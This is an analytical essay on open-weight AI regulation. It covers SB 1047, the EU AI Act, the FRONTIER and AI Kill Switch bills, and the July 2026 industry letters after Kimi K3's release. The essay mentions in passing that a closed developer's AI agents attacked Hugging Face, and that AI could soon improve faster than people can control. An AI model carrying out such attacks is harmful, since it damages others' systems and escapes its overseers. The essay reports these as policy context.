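The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Yann LeCun opposed it. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI jointly wrote to legislators that it might harm open-source developers. Meta's main objection was that no company could publish a model if it might be liable for whatever others did with it. That was a fair objection to the early drafts. By August the bill required reasonable care, so a company that tested its model properly would have had a defence, though nobody could say in advance which tests a court would accept.

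Some critics kept attacking provisions Wiener had already changed. In August Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Fortune that the "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because nobody would build on a model that its original developer might have to turn off. But the June amendment had removed any duty to turn off copies held by others. Andreessen Horowitz was backing Li's company, World Labs, though she may well have held the same view without its money.

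Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August. He dropped plans for a new state regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and largely stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill and said it preferred federal rules. Its opposition is some evidence against the claim that closed developers want safety laws in order to hurt competitors who give their models away.

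Elon Musk endorsed the California bill on 26 August. He said it was a tough call that would upset some people, but that the state should probably pass the bill, and that he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years. His company xAI had published the weights of Grok-1 five months earlier, and the bigger models it was preparing to train would have fallen under the bill. His support could be read cynically, since he was suing OpenAI and had little to lose from a law that also burdened his rivals. xAI also published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, so Musk's record combines open releases with support for regulation and doesn't fit either camp well.

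Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open source. In his veto message he gave other reasons, chiefly that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That argument supports covering more open models, since most of them are small.

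Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it does not make them liable for what others do with published weights. Supporters of open weights fought it far less.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, exempts open models from some of its requirements. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence can skip this, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

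An open model does not qualify for the exemption from paperwork if its licence is too restrictive or if it poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or, like Llama 2's, restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights.

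The European threshold is a tenth of California's. SB 1047 would not have covered the largest Llama 3.1 model, but that model is well above the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3, one of the most capable open models of its time, is below both thresholds, according to outside estimates of its training compute.

The shutdown problem also arises under the EU AI Act, because the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling published weights could do little more than remove the official download page. But the Act doesn't require providers to show in advance that they could retrieve every copy, so open release is still possible even above the threshold. The European exemption therefore matters less than its supporters or critics sometimes suggest. It frees small open models from documentation requirements, and large ones remain legal if the provider can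 show it has dealt with the risks.

### The FRONTIER Act

Bills in Congress have treated open weights in opposite ways. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill of the same name that would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without joining a federal evaluation programme, and that counts releasing an open-source system as deployment. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Zuckerberg about the Llama leak, wrote the bill. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would exempt "fully open-source" models from its disclosure rules. Kimi K3 might not qualify, since Moonshot has not released everything needed to rebuild it.

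The most detailed of the 2026 proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no exemption for open models, but it was clearly written with them in mind. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. One of its examples of a "substantial modification" is releasing a previously closed model's weights, and a developer that makes such a modification must publish a new report with its assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers must also explain how they protect their "nonpublic" weights, which implies that some weights will be public.

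Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish these reports and notify the government of serious incidents. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Meta would easily meet those thresholds, but the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind OLMo, would not.

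The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is nearly the rule *B(c)* ≥ *R(c)* from the earlier example, so an auditor would judge the disagreement between Ana and Tom. The bill also excludes risk from information available elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not easily defend a release by pointing to an equally dangerous model already on Hugging Face. NTIA's definition of marginal risk would have allowed that defence, along with the series of small steps that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

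The strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a developer to stop developing, offering or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

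An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them. Moonshot could comply by taking Kimi K3 off its pages, but by then it would be too late to contain the model. Enforcing the order against a company in Beijing would also be difficult.

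Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### A kill switch, a ban and a subsidy

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office). The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. It covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and applies only to companies that offer such a model through a hosted service or programming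 interface and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A company that only publishes weights is therefore not covered.

This mostly solves the shutdown problem. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting Kimi K3 would have to be able to switch off the copies on its own servers, which it can do. The bill is less clear about a company that sells hosted access to a model and also publishes its weights. That company would need the ability to "shut down such technology", and unlike the amended SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this to the copies the company controls. Adding a sentence with that limit would fix the ambiguity.

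Rep. Ted Lieu's bill is evidently not aimed at open weights. In an interview his office republished on 6 August 2026, he said Congress had to pass the bill that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the bill but points out that its revenue test is based on past revenue, so a new model would start out exempt, although its first day is the most dangerous.

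On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill, which they had not yet introduced (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention open weights. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and permanently ban systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The pause would stop all new frontier models, open or closed. After the pause, the phrase about modification could matter a lot to open developers, because they can't count on their safeguards surviving once the weights are released. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could not do if the weights were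 already public.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, by contrast, would promote the use of American open models. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans's office, the Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using these models and help remove those barriers. It would also study models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, leaks of personal data and help with biological weapons, then publish a comparison with American models. The description mentions no limits on releasing models and no requirement to check American open models for the weapons risks it lists for Chinese ones, although instructions for making a dangerous virus would be equally harmful from either.

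H.R. 10152 moved fastest. It was introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. It then went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, where the FRONTIER Act was also waiting.

### What the White House tests leave out

The administration's voluntary testing programme does not require an act of Congress. According to reports citing unnamed sources, the programme excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. The reports are consistent with the national cyber director's public support for American open-source AI, but that support does not confirm the details.

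The exclusion matters less for Chinese models than it first appears. Washington can't make Moonshot hand over a model before release under a voluntary scheme, but US government testers can download the weights afterwards, as they did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But they would learn what a model can do only after it was public, whereas an American developer such as Meta could have given them access earlier.

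### Present text and later rules

In the first analysis of the FRONTIER Act that Mowshowitz saw, the critic admitted that the bill would not kill open source but condemned it anyway, because a regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks no bill could satisfy such critics, because a law can't both guarantee that anyone may post any open model online, whatever the government later decides, and deal with catastrophic risks that include cyberattacks.

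This claim is right about catastrophes that open models cause, but it is less convincing about AI risk in general. A law that exempted every open model could still have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, which a closed developer's agents carried out, and governments can screen DNA orders without restricting model weights. However, the exemption would leave a recurring gap in protection against hacking, because every few months an open model would catch up with a closed one.

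The critics' fear depends on who can change a threshold and in which direction, and the laws and bills differ on this:

| Law or bill | Models it covers | Who can change the threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A state agency, from 2027, for the operations only | Up or down |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Up or down |
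| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing, from firms earning $500 million | Secretary of Homeland Security, every year | Up or down |

The fear that an official could lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to cover more developers is mostly mistaken. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which would exempt developers from the rules, but could not lower them. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms this reading. The under secretary could still be strict in writing the minimum requirements for safety plans and in licensing the verifiers. The computing threshold is also a fixed number of operations, so it will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, unless someone raises it.

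The fear that the AI Kill Switch Act could be used to ban open weights has a firm basis in its text. The act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise the definitions of covered companies and models every year, taking into account, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. A later secretary could decide that the act covers developers who publish weights, and no open developer could then comply. Mowshowitz accepts that this could happen but thinks the bill changes nothing, because a government that wanted such a ban already has the tools to impose it.

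*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the government can already restrict open weights under existing law. Sanctions on a Chinese company would not stop an American from downloading its published model. Export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and a ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The order that took Anthropic's newest models offline worked because Anthropic runs them as a service. If Stout is right, a clear new power over open weights would give the government an authority it lacks, and its supporters have reason to read the definitions closely.

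The FRONTIER Act would also narrow federal power by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer who distrusts the White House might reasonably prefer that to the present uncertainty about the limits of federal power.

Since 2024, the dispute has shifted from what the bills require toward distrust of how officials might use them. SB 1047 began with a shutdown duty that open developers might have been unable to meet, and its final version still carried a smaller but real burden of liability. The immediate burden of the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills on someone who publishes weights is mainly reporting, and most of the dispute is about what officials might do later. The main exception is the emergency orders, which could block a release under the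 bills as currently written.

Stout would avoid this conflict by regulating companies that provide access to models, since they can see suspicious accounts and payments. This would work well against the fraudulent accounts that Chinese laboratories have used to distill American models, but not against a person running a downloaded model at home. Stout responds that local open models are also the cheapest defence for billions of devices. That is true for spotting phishing emails, but local models would not help much against a biological virus.

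### Trading legal protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading American laboratories from antitrust law if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

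The proposal would give safety advocates the outside testing before release that they have asked for, which neither Meta nor OpenAI has had to accept for its open models. It would also give developers who depend on open weights the steady supply they have asked for, so they would no longer have to wait for a company to change its mind, as Llama's users did. The proposal is also a response to China, whose models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

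The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. That range may be shrinking, because a release has to be better than the best Chinese open model but less capable than whatever the evaluators consider too dangerous, and the Chinese models keep improving. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that they lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber skills, and its 2026 estimate is shorter. If a Chinese open model exceeds the evaluators' limit, no American model could be both competitive and safe by their standard. The laboratories would then have to miss their scheduled releases, or the evaluators would have to decide that another dangerous model adds little to the existing danger.

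## Who signed the July 2026 letters on open weights and on slowing AI?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and by the end of the month people in the AI industry had published two open letters. In one, technology companies asked the US government not to restrict open weights. In the other, employees of AI companies asked it to help develop ways of slowing AI down. OpenAI backed both letters, Anthropic backed only the one about slowing AI, and most other large companies backed only the one about open weights.

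### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot built much of it from 896 sections, called experts, only 16 of which are active at once. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that this leaves about 50 billion weights active at a time. Anyone running K3 still needs enough memory for all of it, and Moonshot itself charged only modestly less for access than Anthropic and OpenAI did.

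Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nathan Lambert, who used to work on OLMo, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the lag behind the frontier, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months and probably six, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort and K3 seemed to do better on tests than in ordinary use.

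Mowshowitz saw no sign that K3 had safeguards against misuse in biology, and Moonshot wrote almost nothing about risks in its technical announcement. In early tests of K3's hacking ability, one tester rated it about level with GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, but another found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most tests. The second result may be weaker because K3 learned partly from the answers of Fable, which refuses hacking requests.

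K3 also revived an argument inside the Trump administration. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, officials had considered several ways to restrict Chinese open models in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which one source said would cut off American access without a licence.
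- It could also use its powers over supply chains, and it circulated draft rules for this.
- Security agencies could publish a warning about Chinese laboratories to put American companies off using their models.
- The president could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these, but some of those officials had left by July 2026. The blacklist might have less effect than the source claimed, because Stout concluded in a legal analysis that sanctions would not stop an American from downloading a published model.

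On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports his claim that Moonshot had an internal platform for this and kept switching access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips. Moonshot denied the distillation, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) notes that several AI researchers questioned whether it was technically plausible.

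Lambert thought distillation had contributed little if anything to K3. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. If either is right, a crackdown on distillation might slow Chinese open models but would not stop them. Kratsios did not attack openness. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem".

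### The companies' letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks AI releases, credits Microsoft with organising it, while Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted it in his first post on X. The threat of limits on Chinese models was the obvious reason for the letter, but Nvidia's copy (2026) does not mention China or K3.

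The signatories compared open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. They argued that start-ups and universities could build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also said that cheaper models would create competition in chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers could keep control of their data and own any improvements they made.

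They also argued that open weights make AI safer because defenders need models about as good as the attackers' and outsiders can examine an open model for flaws. If everyone relied on a few closed models, each would be a "single point of failure" that someone could breach or misuse.

The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights after release, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They thought prohibition was the wrong response and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". A supporter of conditional release could sign this, because it leaves room for later restrictions. But the signatories named no capability threshold, and they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not mention biological weapons, for which waiting for proof of harm is a much worse rule than it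 is for hacking.

They ended by defending distillation as a common and legitimate technique. They accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a problem but wanted narrow legal remedies for it.

The number of signatories grew so quickly that reports give very different figures. There were 25 on 24 July. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Fierce Network counted 77 a few days after the launch. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 as of 3 August. Microsoft later closed the list.

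By then the list included Uber, Spotify, DoorDash and Comcast, which are better known for buying AI than for developing it. The argument about prices is probably reason enough for them to sign. Earlier that week, nearly 200 start-ups had sent President Trump a separate letter asking him not to cut off the open models they build on.

### The employees' letter

Employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. They said these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and they feared that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no good way to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated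 AI development".

The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention open weights. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many senior people could sign. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was still too soft, and objected to opening with AI's potential benefits when experts disagree about how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. One signatory, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, reassured "my accelerationist followers" that they shared the goal of eliminating death and disease, and promised to fight any permanent pause.

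This letter's signature count also rose, from 1,134 on 28 July to 1,224 a day later and 1,324 on 2 August. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which leaves 18 from elsewhere. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who a decade earlier had urged OpenAI to become less open, was on the list by 2 August.

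The signatories were a minority at every company. Mowshowitz quotes a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These percentages don't show what the employees who didn't sign thought. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names but gave their employers'.

### Which companies backed which letter

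Companies signed the open-weights letter. Individuals signed the pacing letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. A Meta researcher's signature on the pacing letter does not commit Meta, so the table shows employees separately.

| Company | Open-weights letter | Pacing letter | Employees among the first 1,134 pacing signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | signed after launch | endorsed | 330 |
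| Anthropic | did not sign | endorsed | 533 |
| Google | signed after launch | no known endorsement | 191 |
| Meta | signed at launch | no known endorsement | 62 |
| Microsoft | signed at launch | no known endorsement | at least 1 |
| Amazon | signed after launch | no known endorsement | at least 1 |
| Nvidia | signed at launch | no known endorsement | few or none |
| SpaceX (xAI) | signed after launch | no known endorsement | few or none |
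| Thinking Machines | did not sign | no known endorsement | at least 6 |

Thinking Machines, an American start-up, did not sign either letter as a company, but its chief scientist signed the pacing letter. The company was also a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models for cybersecurity. The company's absence from the open-weights letter is therefore weak evidence that it opposes open weights.

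OpenAI could back both letters because a company can want the government to leave today's open models alone and also want a way to slow the development of future models. The two aims would conflict if an open model became good enough to automate AI research. Governments might agree to slow the leading laboratories, but anyone with enough computing power could download that model and continue the research. A signatory of both letters would then have to decide whether restricting open weights was still premature.

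Signing also did not commit the companies to publishing any weights or the employees to slowing down. OpenAI could therefore back both letters and keep GPT-5.6 closed while it trained a successor.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI had been moving back towards open weights for eighteen months. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors, Sam Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that it was not the company's highest priority.

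OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model that spring and postponed its release twice, the second time to run more safety tests. It released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Amazon offered both through its Bedrock service, which according to Awesome Capital (2025) had never carried an OpenAI model. Two days after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed.

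OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits a policy of conditional release, because the company had tested an altered version of the model and judged the added risk small. It also fits OpenAI's business interest, since the company gained users among open-source developers without giving away its best product. Altman changed his mind just after DeepSeek's success, which suggests that competition played a part.

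Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide. He told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the pacing letter, and he wants governments, not one company, to make any decision to slow AI. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, but Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a July report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about Chinese open models. A company can consistently want American open models and fewer Chinese ones, though most of the strongest models OpenAI's co-signatories were defending came from China.

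### Amodei's reply

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He has this fear whether or not that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army.

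He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a powerful model will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones for these risks, because developers lose control of them after release. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition and said this had never been his goal.

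He asked for three measures instead of a ban. He wanted America to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he believes can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Finally, he called for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

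Amodei agreed with the companies that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wants tests to settle the question.

His position is a form of conditional release, but it would restrict open models more than his rejection of a ban suggests. The strongest open models are Chinese, so if the controls on chips and distillation worked, the next Kimi would be weaker or arrive later. He partly accepts this, saying that chip controls would indirectly reduce the risk of misuse by slowing the training of models that American law can't reach.

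Mandatory testing could also amount to a ban on publishing strong models. Suppose Anthropic and Meta each build a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Anthropic runs its model behind filters that block nearly all such requests, so the model might pass. Meta wants to publish its model's weights, so a fair test has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Meta's model would then fail and could not be released.

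Amodei could reply that the results differ because the risks differ, which is a good answer if the closed model's filters work and nobody steals its weights. He also said testing should decide whether open models are riskier, and mentioned new training methods that might make them safer. But he did not say in the post how much risk is too much or what should happen to a model that fails. If failing a test meant no release, a regulator who shared Anthropic's view of GLM-5.3 would have blocked that model.

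Moonshot and Z.ai would not have to obey an American testing law, as Amodei recognises. He wrote that tests would have to be global to be effective and that Beijing might cooperate on preventing biological weapons. Until Beijing did, a strict American test would mainly stop American companies from publishing their weights, and people who wanted a strong open model would download a Chinese one.

### Accusations of self-interest

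David Sacks, an investor and former Trump AI adviser who still had influence in the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' unnamed sources said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the laboratories, and if the claim refers to Anthropic, Amodei's post contradicts it.

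Anthropic had a financial motive. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and a strong free model makes such a valuation harder to defend. Sacks also called the company hypocritical for training on other people's work while objecting when others train on Claude's answers. The complaint has some force, because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, but it has no bearing on whether open models are dangerous.

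Amodei's conduct offers some evidence that he is sincere. He opposed the policy that would have protected his business most directly, and refusing to sign left Anthropic isolated when it could have joined OpenAI and Google with almost no downside. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the laboratories' calls to slow down was "very suspicious". She thought they were worried about both safety and their business, and she is probably right.

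The same suspicion applies to Nvidia. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia also wants many modest companies to train and run models because none of them will be strong enough to design its own chips, as Google and Amazon do. Amodei's chip controls would also cost Nvidia sales in China.

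Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, counts academics like himself among the interested parties because they depend on open models for their research. His more serious complaint is that this self-interest hides the question of who will pay for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software, but training a large model takes expensive chips and electricity. If Chinese companies did distill American models, they relied on training that closed companies paid for.

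Axios concluded that the industry was dividing along economic lines, with chip and cloud companies in favour of open weights and the closed laboratories sceptical. That division explains Nvidia's enthusiasm and Anthropic's absence, but not why OpenAI and Google signed. They may have signed because the letter required so little of them.

### Ball against Casado and Sacks

The angriest exchange was between people who all oppose heavy regulation of AI. Before joining OpenAI, Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, where he helped write the Action Plan that encouraged open models. On 17 July he posted six observations on K3, which onusoz (2026) reproduces. He wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" and that he was surprised accelerationists were so excited about them.

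His reason was that open models "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in data centres and chips. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year from customers and spends $4 billion running its models, leaving $6 billion to train the next one. If a free rival forces it to cut prices by 30% and usage stays the same, its income falls to $7 billion and it has only $3 billion left for training. Investors who expect this will also put less money into the company.

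Ball suspected that accelerationists liked open weights because governments can't control them, and that this lack of control helped protect the rest of AI from regulation. He called this "not a bad strategy" but thought it led to an outcome accelerationists should hate. If nobody can make money from frontier models, he argued, the state will have to provide them as public infrastructure, which is what he meant by "full AI communism". He recalled that when he was in government, supposed accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models with a subsidy and give them away.

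He thought he might accept the open release of K3 because it made the world only slightly more dangerous. He expected later models to be dangerous enough for people to notice. He was surprised that China allowed the release, and thought it did so mostly because Chinese leaders did not take advanced AI seriously enough, and partly because of a shortage of computing power for serving customers, which American export controls had helped cause.

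Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, replied, "What a stupid thing to say." Sacks made his remark about the closed laboratories two days after Ball's post and called on the rest of Silicon Valley to defend open competition. Neither man addressed the point about investment. Casado's firm invests in companies that build on cheap models, so he gains when the price of AI falls.

Lambert thought Ball was right that open models would shrink the closed companies' profits and slow progress towards the most powerful AI, though OpenAI and Anthropic would still be among the most valuable companies. But open models also speed up the spread of AI, because more businesses can afford it and adapt it to their own work. So Ball and Casado can both call themselves accelerationists, since Ball was talking about how fast the best models improve, while Casado's investments depend more on how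 fast people put AI to use. Lambert also thought "communism" was a poor choice of word and had caused much of the anger.

Ball's argument about investment depends on open models being cheap, and he doubted that K3 was. Willison (2026) found that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that most charged the same as Moonshot. Nvidia would also dispute that investment must fall, since companies running open models need chips too. Ball's argument about subsidies is stronger. In their letter a week after his post, the companies asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared training data, though this is still much less than a state-run AI service.

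If Ball is right about investment, someone who wants AI to slow down has a reason to welcome open weights. Lambert welcomes the delay because it gives people more time to solve hard problems. A safety advocate might not, because a release that takes money from the frontier laboratories also gives everyone a strong model without safeguards, and a laboratory short of money may cut its safety research.

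Ball signed the pacing letter eleven days after his post. He wrote that he did not know whether or when AI would need to slow down, but that having no plan for slowing it would be negligent. He therefore objected to one way of slowing AI while helping to prepare another. Perhaps he cares less about whether AI slows down than about what causes it to, since governments could reverse a deliberate pause, whereas a loss of investment might last.

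Ball's post gave Sacks some grounds for suspicion. Ball predicted that the administration would decide its best strategy was to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open models without banning them. Agencies could publish warnings that "needn't be that well justified", and banks and other regulated businesses would avoid the models. He presented this as a forecast, but he worked for a company that would benefit from the strategy, and he called the right amount of such pressure "a happy middle ground".

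By 5 August the administration had not settled on any such policy. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that restrictions on Chinese models were still being negotiated, separately from the new testing programme. In 2025 a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that the administration had not listed them. China might restrict access first, since its Ministry of Commerce was considering export controls on model weights, according to Fierce Network. The controls would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through Chinese companies' servers but not download new ones.
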